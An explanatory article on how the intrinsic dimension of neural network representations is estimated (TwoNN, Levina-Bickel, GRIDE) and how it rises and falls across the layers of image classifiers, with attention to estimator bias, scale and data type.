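# The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across the layers of deep networks

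## What is the intrinsic dimension of a layer, and how is it measured?

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the set locally. To measure it in a deep neural network, researchers pass a collection of images or texts through the network, record each layer's outputs, and estimate the ID of those outputs layer by layer.

A network is a sequence of layers, each made of units. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, its activation. The list of a layer's activations is a vector, called the layer's representation of that input. A layer with 4,096 units turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers, or one point in a space with 4,096 axes, so a thousand photographs become a cloud of a thousand points. The next layer maps each point to a new one, in a space that may have more or fewer axes. In a language model, each layer produces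 a vector for every word or word fragment, so researchers must choose how to represent a whole text as one point. They often keep only the vector at the last position, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that depends on the whole text.

The number of axes is the layer's embedding dimension, which is set by the network's design. The ID is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud. For example, if a sheet of paper dotted with ink is loosely rolled up in a room, locating a dot in the room takes three coordinates, so the embedding dimension is 3. Locating the dot on the sheet takes only two, even when the sheet is rolled up, so the ID is 2. A linear measure, which counts straight directions of variance, would return 3 for the same sheet. The gap between embedding dimension and ID is far wider in networks. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic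 dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated an ID of about 19 for a layer with about 100,000 units in the image classifier VGG-16.

In many trained networks, the estimated ID rises over the early layers, peaks, and then falls toward the output. Ansuini and colleagues called this profile the "hunchback".

"Intrinsic dimension" also has an unrelated meaning, the number of directions in weight space that training needs to reach a given performance.

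### The true dimension and the estimate

With the sheet of paper we know the answer before we start. Nobody knows it for a cloud inside a network, so the definition has to work from distances alone. Take a point $x$ in the cloud and draw a ball of radius $r$ around it. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the amount of sheet inside the ball. In a solid block, doubling the radius multiplies the amount by eight. In general the amount grows like $r^d$, and the exponent $d$ is the dimension at $x$. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, take this growth rate as the true ID, under its usual name of pointwise dimension:

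$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball and $P$ is the probability that a randomly drawn representation falls inside it. Mathematicians have several other definitions of dimension, some based on covering the set with small pieces, others on the share of pairs of points that lie close together. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) review these definitions and note that they all give the same dimension for a smooth manifold (a set that looks flat under enough magnification, as the rolled sheet does) if the points have an ordinary density on it. The choice of definition rarely matters here.

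A more serious difficulty is that the definition takes a limit as distances shrink to zero, but distinct points in a finite dataset are always some minimum distance apart. A single curve can be drawn through any thousand points, which would make the dataset one-dimensional. The curve would be very crooked and would put points that are close in space far apart along its length, but the data alone do not show which points should count as neighbours. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the support of the distribution behind a dataset has an intrinsic dimension, not the dataset itself. For a layer, the support is the set of representations that inputs of this kind could produce. The more sharply that set may bend, the more likely a sample is to give the wrong dimension.

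An estimator takes a finite sample and returns an estimate of the ID. It is consistent if the estimate approaches the true ID as the sample grows without limit, but consistency doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from only 500 images.

### TwoNN

Much of the work on layers estimates intrinsic dimension with TwoNN (two nearest neighbours), introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). For each point, it needs only the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second-nearest.

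The only substantial assumption is that the density of points is roughly constant around each point, out to its second-nearest neighbour. The density can vary by any amount from one part of the cloud to another.

Now take the ball around a point whose radius is $r_2$. By construction exactly one other point lies inside it, the nearest neighbour. Since the density is uniform, that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within the smaller radius $r_2/m$, for some number $m$ greater than 1, equals the ratio of the two volumes, and volumes in $d$ dimensions go as the $d$-th power of the radius:

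$$\Pr\left(r_1 \le \frac{r_2}{m}\right) = \frac{(r_2/m)^d}{r_2^d} = m^{-d}$$

The left side is the probability that the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ is at least $m$. Differentiating gives the density of the ratio:

$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

This is a Pareto distribution whose only unknown is $d$. It depends on neither the density of the data nor the embedding dimension. Facco and colleagues derive the same formula in more steps. They show that the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours follow an exponential distribution whose rate is the local density, then take the ratio of two shell volumes so that the density cancels.

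If $\mu$ has this distribution, then $\ln \mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. So one computes the ratio for every point, averages the logarithms, and inverts:

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } \ln \mu_i}$$

If we treat the ratios as independent, the same formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of $d$, the value that makes the observed ratios most probable.

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198, 0.1823 and 0.0770. The mean of these logarithms is 0.0846, so the estimated intrinsic dimension is 1/0.0846, or about 11.8.

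Five points are far too few, and other versions of TwoNN give different estimates from the same data. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, replace $n$ with $n-1$ in the numerator to remove a small-sample bias, which turns 11.8 into 9.5. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) has a version that uses only the median ratio, $\ln 2 / \ln \mu$, which gives 9.0 here. The original algorithm sorts the ratios, plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$, where $F$ is the fraction of ratios no larger than the one plotted, and takes the slope of a straight line through the origin. With the largest ratio left out, as the method requires, the five points give 14.2.

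These versions converge as the number of points grows. The variance formula of Denti and colleagues gives the estimate a standard deviation of $d/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 58% of the true value with five points, about 4.5% with 500 and 1.4% with 5,000. This includes only random sampling error and assumes that the ratios are independent. They are not quite, because nearby points share neighbours, but thinning the sample to remove the overlaps barely changes the result.

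Leaving out the largest ratios also makes the estimate more robust. Facco and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional Cauchy-type distribution, whose heavy tails produce a few points with a second neighbour much farther away than the first. The estimated dimension was 6.05 using all the ratios and 22.16 after discarding the largest 10%. Trimming made almost no difference on data without such heavy tails. The estimate went from 14.09 to 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined to eliminate its edges, and stayed at 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet. The Swiss roll result supports the method because two neighbours per point were enough to recover the dimension of a strongly curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

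High dimensions are harder to estimate because the distances to the first and second neighbours become nearly equal. The mean of $\mu$ is $d/(d-1)$, so on a surface, with $d=2$, the second neighbour is on average twice as far away as the first. At $d=20$ it is about 5% farther, and at $d=100$ about 1%. The estimate for a 100-dimensional cloud therefore depends on differences in distance of around 1%. If the mean logarithm of $\mu$ is measured as 0.011 instead of 0.010, the estimate falls from 100 to 91. The same error of 0.001 at a true ID of 2 would change the estimate from 2.000 to 1.996.

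### Estimators with more neighbours

TwoNN is the smallest member of an older family. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published a maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004 that uses the distances to the first $k$ neighbours. Write $T_i(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th neighbour. The formula, in the form Schulte and Rügamer give, is

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

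As before, given the ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour, the other $k-1$ neighbours lie uniformly inside it, so each provides separate information about $d$. With $k=2$ the sum has a single term, $\ln(r_2/r_1)$, and the formula reduces to TwoNN applied at a single point.

The last step is to combine the estimates $\hat d(x)$ from different points. Levina and Bickel averaged them directly, but David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out soon afterwards that one should average their reciprocals and invert the result, which has become the usual practice. The difference is large when there are few neighbours. In the example above, the five separate estimates run from 5.5 to 50.5 and average 20.0, while averaging their reciprocals and inverting gives 11.8.

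Using more neighbours makes the estimate more precise. In the formula of Denti and colleagues, the variance is $d^2/(n(k-1)-2)$, so with 500 points, going from 2 to 20 neighbours cuts the standard deviation from 4.5% of the true value to about 1%. The real gain is smaller because larger neighbourhoods overlap more, which undermines the independence the formula assumes. The drawback is that the density now has to be constant out to the twentieth neighbour. The user also has to choose $k$. When Binnie and colleagues tuned settings of this sort on benchmark datasets, they often found overfitting, with the best setting for one dataset failing to carry over to others.

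GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) goes another way. It keeps a single ratio per point, as TwoNN does, but takes it between neighbours farther out: the distance to neighbour number $n_2$ divided by the distance to neighbour number $n_1$. Denti and colleagues derive the density of this ratio under the same assumption of locally constant density:

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-n_1 d-1}\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2-n_1-1}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

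$B$ is the Beta function, a normalising constant here. When $n_1=1$ and $n_2=2$, the bracket disappears and the density reduces to that of TwoNN. Other choices give no simple formula for the best $d$, but the likelihood can be maximised quickly by computer because $d$ is the only unknown.

GRIDE is usually run with $n_2 = 2n_1$, using neighbours 2 and 1, then 4 and 2, then 8 and 4, and so on. For example, Schulte and Rügamer use six such pairs on language models, up to neighbours 64 and 32. Each pair gives an estimate at a different neighbourhood size, using the full dataset. The Levina-Bickel estimator combines all distances up to the $k$-th neighbour into one estimate, whereas a series of GRIDE estimates shows how the estimated dimension changes with neighbourhood size.

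### Scale

The measured dimension depends on the scale. A tightly rolled sheet of paper is three-dimensional at a hundredth of a millimetre, because paper has thickness. At a centimetre it is a two-dimensional surface, and from across the room it is a one-dimensional line. The strict definition takes the limit as distances shrink to zero, so it gives a dimension of 3, which is correct but not useful.

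Facco and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry. A molecule of $N$ atoms can in principle move in $3N$ directions, and an ideal estimator with unlimited data would give $3N$. Most of those motions are tiny because neighbouring atoms restrict each other's movement. A chemist wants the number of "soft" directions, along which the molecule moves appreciably. In the literature on ID, "noise" refers to the remaining directions, which are many and small in extent, and which dominate the count at short distances.

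At large distances, the shape of the data can distort the estimate. Once the ball around a point on a Swiss roll is wide enough to reach the next turn, it includes points from that turn too, and their number grows with the radius as it would in a solid. The density is also less likely to be constant over a large region. When the ball approaches the size of the whole cloud, there are no more points to add, and the estimate falls. The estimate is therefore reliable only at intermediate distances, if at all.

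A test by Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, shows how misleading short distances can be. They generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three-dimensional space. A single parameter determines all three coordinates, so the true ID is 1. They then added random noise to each coordinate and tried to recover the true ID.

| Estimator | Points in the sample | Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
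|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5,000 | 1 and 2 | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN | 1,000 | 1 and 2 | 2.99 | 2.81 to 3.18 |
| TwoNN | 50 | 1 and 2 | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN | 5 | 1 and 2 | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 2 and 4 | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 250 and 500 | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 750 and 1,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

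TwoNN on the full sample returns 3, the dimension of the noise. GRIDE's estimate falls to 1 only when the neighbourhood holds nearly a third of the data. The confidence intervals can also be misleading. With the 100th and 200th neighbours, the interval is very narrow but far from the true dimension, because it accounts for sampling error but not for the error from measuring at the wrong scale.

Two checks for this are in common use. Facco and colleagues proposed deleting points at random and estimating again. Deletion leaves neighbours farther apart, so TwoNN measures dimension at a larger scale. The estimate is then plotted against the number of points to find a plateau, a range over which it stays constant. Facco and colleagues tried this on 50,000 points from a flat plane with slight noise in 20 further directions. The estimate held steady at 2 at around 1,000 points. It rose with many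 more points, because neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect it, and fell toward 1 with very few, because two points always lie on a line. Ansuini and colleagues ran this check on VGG-16 by splitting their images into as many as 20 parts, estimating on each part and averaging.

Subsampling wastes data, as the 5-point row of the table shows. GRIDE can instead keep every point and vary the neighbours used, and one looks for a range of neighbour numbers over which the estimate stays flat. In a trial with 50,000 points from a noisy two-dimensional Gaussian, Denti and colleagues found that this method reached the correct value at shorter distances than subsampled TwoNN did. Subsampling also added its own bias once the subsets shrank to a dozen points. The same trial is the reason for comparing neighbours whose ranks differ by a factor of two. With that factor, the estimate had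 fallen to about 2.1 at an average neighbour distance of 0.08, whereas with a factor of 50 it reached that value only at 0.18.

Results on real data are less clear. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel digit images, Facco and colleagues found a plateau between 300 and 500 points at an ID of 13.4, in line with earlier estimates of 12 to 14. The full set would have given a higher estimate because of noise. For 598 pictures of a face under varying pose and lighting, where the accepted ID is 3, they got 3.5. For a simulation of a short piece of RNA, they found no clear plateau. The estimate was still rising slowly at 9,512 configurations, where it was 8.5 or 9.5 depending on how they measured distance between configurations.

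Both checks are much less informative in high dimension. The typical distance to a neighbour scales as the $d$-th root of the volume available per point, so deleting nine points out of ten increases neighbour distances by a factor of about 3.2 when the ID is 2, but by only 2.3% when the ID is 100. When the ID is 100, going from the 2nd neighbour to the 64th increases the distance by only 3.5%. An estimate of 100 that is stable under subsampling has therefore been tested only over a very narrow range of scales. Its stability is some evidence against a gross sampling artefact, but little evidence that the estimate would hold at a scale ten times larger or smaller.

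*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of neighbourhood part of the estimation.

### Estimates run low in high dimension

Even without noise or curvature, nearest-neighbour estimators become inaccurate when the true ID is large. Ansuini and colleagues found that TwoNN is very accurate on finite samples when the ID is below about 20, but "moderately" underestimates higher IDs, and more so where the density is uneven. They therefore ask readers to treat any estimate above 20 as a lower bound.

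Estimators of this kind underestimate high dimensions because there are too few points. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, a region around the centre needs a radius of about 0.02 to contain two of them in 2 dimensions, 0.46 in 10 dimensions, 0.86 in 50 and 0.92 in 100. A "local" neighbourhood in 100 dimensions therefore reaches almost to the edge of the ball. Most points are not at the centre but close to the surface, where almost all the volume lies in high dimension, so their neighbourhoods extend past the edge of the data. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly with the radius than $r^d$, which lowers the estimated dimension.

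More data would fix this in principle. Reducing the radius in the example to one half requires $2^{d+1}$ points, which is about two million for $d=20$ and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for $d=100$. Studies of layers have used samples of 500 to 10,000 points. In *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019) called all existing estimators unreliable wherever the data are locally too sparse. They designed an estimator for that situation based on the tangent space (the flat approximation to the manifold at a point).

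There is some disagreement about whether TwoNN overestimates or underestimates at moderate dimension. Facco and colleagues, who tested up to dimension 20, wrote that it overestimates on Gaussians and on cubes with edges, and attributed this to the sharp boundaries. But the same paper says that estimates on its artificial datasets grow slowly as points are added, which seems to conflict with this, since an estimate that grows to the right value must start below it. TwoNN clearly overestimates on the heavy-tailed Cauchy data, where it gave about 22 for a true dimension of 20. DANCo, which also uses the angles between neighbours, gave about 13 on the same data, so at dimension 20 the choice of estimator can matter more than the sample.

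Estimates of larger intrinsic dimensions tend to be too low. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension, and applied both TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours. Both underestimated the dimension, the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased, and other choices of $k$ did not fix this. The bias appeared even under ideal conditions, with uniform density, no noise and no curvature. Schulte and Rügamer object that earlier demonstrations stopped at small dimensions, where the bias looks harmless, while the vectors inside current models have thousands of entries. The newest version of the image model DINO, for example, produces vectors with 4,096 entries.

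The size of the embedding space does not by itself make the estimates too low. When Schulte and Rügamer held the true ID at 50 and varied the dimension of the embedding space, the estimates stayed too low by about the same amount. Ansuini and colleagues had earlier embedded artificial data of known ID in 100,000 dimensions and found no significant loss of accuracy. Both results are expected, because the estimators use only the distances between points, and adding empty axes does not change those distances.

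The bias can distort comparisons between layers because it does more than compress high values. Compression alone would preserve the layers' order, and a hump in the estimates would still reflect a hump in the true ID, only a taller one. But layers also differ in how unevenly their points are spread, how sharply the cloud bends and how much of it lies near an edge. Each of these affects the estimate on its own, so two layers with the same true ID can get different estimates. Schulte and Rügamer go further and deny that the estimates preserve even the order of the layers, relying on a theorem about maps that stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor.

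## What profile do image classifiers show?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "koala". Most classifiers that researchers have measured layer by layer are convolutional networks. Their convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and output one grid of numbers per filter, which records how well each patch matches that filter. Pooling layers shrink the grids by merging neighbouring positions. At the end, one or more fully connected layers turn the result into a score for each label. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before.

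Before 2019, researchers had measured the dimension of representations mostly in small networks or in single layers of large ones. Ansuini and colleagues measured it throughout classifiers then in wide use. They started with a VGG-16 already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers with new ones, which they trained on computer-generated pictures of 40 objects. The full set of 1,440 pictures showed each object in 36 views that differed in rotation, position and size. They used 30 views of each object for training, and the network then recognised the object in about 88% of the remaining views.

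The TwoNN estimate peaked at the first pooling layer, after only two of the network's thirteen convolutional layers, and fell at every later layer measured. The estimate of about 19 in a layer of about 100,000 units comes from the fourth pooling layer, so it is part of the decline. Random subsets of very different sizes gave similar estimates. Training on these 40 objects can't have caused the rise, because the layers where it occurs kept their ImageNet weights.

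### Fourteen networks on ImageNet

The result from one network and 40 rendered objects could be a special case, so Ansuini and colleagues repeated the measurement on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. These were AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012; eight VGGs, with 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers, each with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations; and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, which have shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output.

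Ansuini and colleagues used the seven ImageNet categories with the most photographs: five kinds of dog, koalas and butterflies. They took 500 photographs from each category and treated each category as a separate cloud of points. At each layer, they ran TwoNN on 450 of the 500 points, drawn at random, and repeated this five times. They averaged the estimates over the repeats, then over the seven categories.

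In every network, the estimated ID rose to a peak or plateau, then fell to its lowest value at the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, the peak was between 100 and 120, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, or roughly layers 4 to 7 of the 18-layer ResNet and layers 30 to 61 of the 152-layer one. Plotted against relative depth, the two families' curves nearly coincide, especially where they rise. Deeper networks apparently stretch the same profile over more layers. The position of the peak is only approximate. In the VGGs, for example, Ansuini and colleagues measured only the pooling and fully connected layers, about eight points per network.

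The hump in intrinsic dimension doesn't simply follow the number of units in each layer. In VGG-16, the estimated intrinsic dimension kept growing after the number of units had begun to drop substantially.

The estimate at the output was often around 10, and Ansuini and colleagues offered a reason to expect this. If each output coordinate could take only two values, separating 1,000 categories would require at least 10 coordinates, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The argument is loose because the coordinates are real numbers, so 1,000 separate clusters would fit along a single line. It also applies to all the categories together, while the estimates in the survey come from one category at a time.

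In the survey, AlexNet's estimated ID rises less than that of the other networks, and its curve doesn't match their common curve. The curves for the seven individual categories have broadly the same shape, so a single unusual category doesn't explain the difference. A small network trained on MNIST digits showed no rise. Doimo (2025), in the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, measured AlexNet again with GRIDE on 90,000 photographs from 300 categories and found both a rise and a fall. In the thesis, the ID peaks in the first third of both AlexNet and VGG-19, but the class structure that goes with a falling ID starts to grow at layer 4 of AlexNet and layer 12 of VGG-19, which are half and nearly two-thirds of the way through. The estimate may therefore fall only slowly at first.

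Other researchers have reproduced the basic shape. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise when they estimated ID separately for each ImageNet category in ResNet-34, and again in other pre-trained classifiers. A mixture of categories with different dimensions therefore can't explain the rise. They deny, however, that the curves reflect the true ID.

### How high is the peak?

The peak of 100 to 120 is best read as a lower bound, because nearest-neighbour methods underestimate intrinsic dimension when it is high, and averaging over repeats and categories doesn't remove that bias.

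Magai (2023), in *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning*, measured this bias on realistic images made by BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. Magai fixed some of the numbers at zero and let the rest vary, so the ID of the images could not exceed the count of free numbers.

The test also included a less familiar estimator, the persistent homological dimension. It connects the points with the shortest tree of straight segments and measures how the tree's total length grows with the number of points $n$. In $d$ dimensions the length grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$, so doubling the number of points multiplies the length by 1.41 when $d=2$ and by 1.87 when $d=10$.

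| Free inputs to BigGAN | TwoNN | Levina-Bickel | Persistent homological dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 11 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 20 | 19 | 17.7 |
| 24 | 24 | 23 | 23.5 |
| 32 | 28 | 26 | 30 |
| 48 | 30 | 28 | 32 |
| 64 | 38 | 33 | 43.2 |
| 96 | 36 | 28 | 46.6 |

With up to about 24 free inputs, the TwoNN estimate stays within a few dimensions of the number of free inputs. With more, it is far below that number, and it decreases between 64 and 96 free inputs. The true ID may also be somewhat lower than the number of free inputs, because BigGAN may turn different inputs into nearly the same picture. But freeing more inputs can only add pictures, so the true ID can't have decreased. For images like these, a TwoNN estimate in the high thirties is compatible with a wide range of true values.

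A larger sample helps less than one might hope. Doimo repeated the measurement on ResNet-152 with the 90,000 photographs, using GRIDE up to the 512th neighbour and TwoNN on smaller and smaller subsets, down to about 350 images. Both methods gave similar estimates, which fell as the neighbourhoods grew, especially in the layers where they were highest. At the peak, the subsampled TwoNN estimate was less stable than GRIDE's.

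This differs from the stability that Ansuini and colleagues reported for VGG-16 on the 40 objects. The cause could be edge effects in the wide neighbourhoods or noise in the narrow ones. In either case, the height of the peak depends on the number of images and on which neighbours the estimator compares, and so does the ID at the output. For the 895 ImageNet categories with 1,300 training images each, Doimo estimated output IDs between 13 and 29, averaging 19, somewhat above the values of around 10 in the earlier survey.

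Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tried to correct the bias directly by building on DANCo. For each candidate dimension, DANCo draws a synthetic sample from a ball of that dimension, with as many points as the real data. It then returns the dimension whose sample best matches the data in the distances and angles between neighbours. Since the synthetic sample has equally few points, much of the bias should cancel.

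Huang and colleagues compared two ways of matching the angles. The "Full" version matches both the average angle and the spread of angles, while the "Profiled" version matches only the spread. They applied both versions to AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, again with seven ImageNet categories and samples of 500 images. The estimates from TwoNN, the Levina-Bickel estimator and a Profiled version that takes its distances from GRIDE all rose and then fell across the layers in a similar way.

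The two calibrations gave different heights. They disagreed most at the peak of the Profiled curve, where the Full estimates were 100 to 214 dimensions lower. The Profiled peak must therefore have been above 200 in at least one of the four networks, about twice the height that Ansuini and colleagues reported.

A simulation by Huang and colleagues gives some reason to trust the Profiled values more. They generated a cloud of dimension 70 in which some points had much larger coordinates overall than others, as a network's unnormalised activations do. Matching both features of the angles gave an estimate of 22.8, and matching only the spread gave 66.7. This single artificial example doesn't settle the height of the peak in a real network. But a gap of 100 dimensions or more between two versions of one method suggests that the shape of the curve is far better established than the dimension estimates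 themselves.

### What the images look like at the peak

A high ID estimate does not show how the images are arranged. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, studied this arrangement in ResNet-152 using 90,000 training images, 300 from each of 300 ImageNet categories. The network's estimated ID peaks at layer 34 of 153, a relative depth of 0.22.

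Their main tool is the neighbourhood overlap between two layers. For each image $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in layer $l$ and in layer $m$, and call these sets $\mathcal{N}^l(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}^m(i)$. The overlap is the fraction of neighbours that the two sets share, averaged over all $N$ images:

$$\chi^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}^l(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^m(i)|}{k}$$

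An overlap of 1 means that every image has the same neighbours in both layers, and 0 means that none of the neighbours are the same. They used $k=30$ and found similar results for a wide range of other values.

The first layer replaces most of each image's nearest neighbours, leaving an overlap with the input of about 0.2. After that, each layer up to layer 142 keeps about 95% of the neighbours from the layer before. The small changes accumulate, and by about layer 34 the overlap with the input has vanished. So at the peak in intrinsic dimension, an image's nearest neighbours are no longer the images with the most similar pixels.

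Doimo and colleagues also looked for clusters, defined as separate peaks in the density of points. The input has two large clusters, which roughly divide the photographs into light and dark. This division does not help tell a dog from a ship. By layer 34 it is gone, and the whole dataset forms a single cluster with no visible trace of the categories.

They describe this cluster as a high-dimensional hypersphere with very few images near the centre. This arrangement produces hubs, points that are neighbours of a large share of the others. Suppose most points lie at about the same distance $R$ from the centre. In high dimension, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so two of these points are typically about $\sqrt{2}R$, or $1.41R$, apart. A point at the centre is only about $R$ from each of them, so it is closer to nearly all of them than they are to one another.

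The hubs in ResNet-152 appear in far more neighbourhoods than the average image does. An average image appears in 30 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods, since each neighbourhood contains 30 images. At layer 34, the most frequent image appears in 75,663 of them, or 84%, and the ten most frequent images appear in almost half. These images mostly show simple patterns, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background. To check this, Doimo and colleagues computed the entropy of each image's pixel values, which is low when a few values account for most of the pixels. The average entropy of an image's neighbours was lowest in the intermediate layers, especially at the peak.

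Hubs could also distort the estimated ID. TwoNN assumes that density is locally constant, which is doubtful for a point in the outer shell whose nearest neighbours lie near the centre. Ansuini and colleagues argued that subsampling guards against this, because deleting images at random also removes hubs. But a random half of the images still contains about half of the hubs, and the most central remaining images would probably replace the deleted ones as hubs. A stable estimate under subsampling is therefore weak evidence that hubs have no effect.

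Estimated ID starts to decline from its peak about a hundred layers before images of the same category become neighbours. By layer 97 the single cluster has split into two, and over the following layers one comes to hold mostly animals and the other mostly man-made objects. At layer 142, only about 10% of an image's neighbours share its category, but this share rises to about 72% within roughly ten layers. Grouping by category can therefore account for at most the last part of the decline.

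### Natural and medical images

All the results so far on the peak's height and position come from photographs, mostly from ImageNet. In *Pre-processing and Compression*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four sets of natural images with seven sets of medical scans. They trained each of six networks (VGG-13, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) on a task with two possible answers, such as whether a brain scan shows a haemorrhage. For the natural images, they averaged over five randomly chosen pairs of categories.

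For their main results, Konz and Mazurowski applied the Levina-Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours to 1,750 training images per task, all resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives the highest estimated ID in each case and the relative depth at which it occurs, averaged over the six networks, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Images and task | Peak estimated ID | Relative depth of the peak |
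|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs, two categories | 39 ± 4 | 0.40 ± 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, two categories | 39 ± 9 | 0.65 ± 0.14 |
| SVHN | House numbers, two digits | 26 ± 6 | 0.77 ± 0.24 |
| MNIST | Handwriting, two digits | 14 ± 3 | 0.47 ± 0.24 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray, fluid around the lungs | 34 ± 7 | 0.40 ± 0.16 |
| OAI | Knee X-ray, osteoarthritis | 26 ± 4 | 0.65 ± 0.22 |
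| DBC | Breast MRI, cancer | 23 ± 5 | 0.23 ± 0.14 |
| BraTS | Brain MRI, tumour | 21 ± 5 | 0.40 ± 0.10 |
| MURA | Bone and joint X-ray, abnormality | 21 ± 5 | 0.40 ± 0.16 |
| RSNA-IH-CT | Brain CT, haemorrhage | 17 ± 3 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| Prostate MRI | Prostate MRI, cancer risk | 6 ± 1 | 0.05 ± 0.00 |

On average, intrinsic dimension peaks at a relative depth of 0.57 for natural images and 0.35 for medical ones. The gap persists with training sets as small as 500 images. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features than recognising everyday objects does, so that a network can finish its preliminary processing earlier.

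The individual rows support this less well than the averages do. ImageNet peaks at 0.40, as do the chest X-rays, brain tumour scans and bone X-rays, and the knee X-rays peak as late as CIFAR-10. The prostate scans also lower the medical average. Their highest estimate comes at a relative depth of 0.05 in every network, so there is hardly any rise. Without them, the medical average would be 0.40, the same as ImageNet.

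The natural average depends heavily on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Enlarging them to 224 pixels makes them smooth, without fine detail, so the first few layers, which process small patches, may extract little from them. The difference could therefore come from resolution rather than from how abstract the task is. Konz and Mazurowski didn't separate the two.

Reporting only where the maximum lies also doesn't show whether there is a hump, because even a nearly flat curve has a maximum. The location of the MNIST peak varies widely across the six networks, as would be expected if the curves were close to flat. When Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the estimated ID rose and fell across the layers, but when they trained it on MNIST, the ID was low and almost constant. It also stayed almost constant when they shrank the digits and placed them at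 random positions in a larger image. A deep convolutional network therefore doesn't produce a hump from every kind of data.

The data also affect the height of the peak. Across the eleven datasets, Konz and Mazurowski found that the peak was roughly double the estimated ID of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation stayed between 0.81 and 0.91 for the smaller training sets. Eleven datasets is a small sample, though, and some of the correlation may come from the estimator, since any bias it has on a certain kind of image could affect both quantities.

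Intrinsic dimension peaks at 39 for ImageNet here, compared with 100 to 120 in the 14-network survey. The two studies differ in estimator, number of categories and amount of training data, and none of these alone explains the gap. The average peak for natural images also rose with the size of the training set, from 22 with 500 images to 29 with 1,750. This is consistent with reading the peak as a lower bound, but Konz and Mazurowski trained new networks for each size, so the networks changed too.

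### Equal width and a different training objective

In the standard VGG and ResNet designs, the number of filters and the size of the grids change across the network, which makes it hard to separate the effect of depth from that of width. Magai avoided part of this problem by building each convolutional network from ten blocks with 128 filters each. The networks included a VGG, a ResNet, an SE-ResNet (which also learns to reweight its filters) and MobileNetV2, a design for phones.

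Magai averaged each filter's grid to a single number, so every block represented an image as 128 numbers. With CIFAR-10 images, the persistent homological dimension still rose toward the middle blocks and fell toward the output. The rise therefore doesn't require a growing embedding dimension. The final drop is less informative, because the last layer has far fewer units than the blocks before it.

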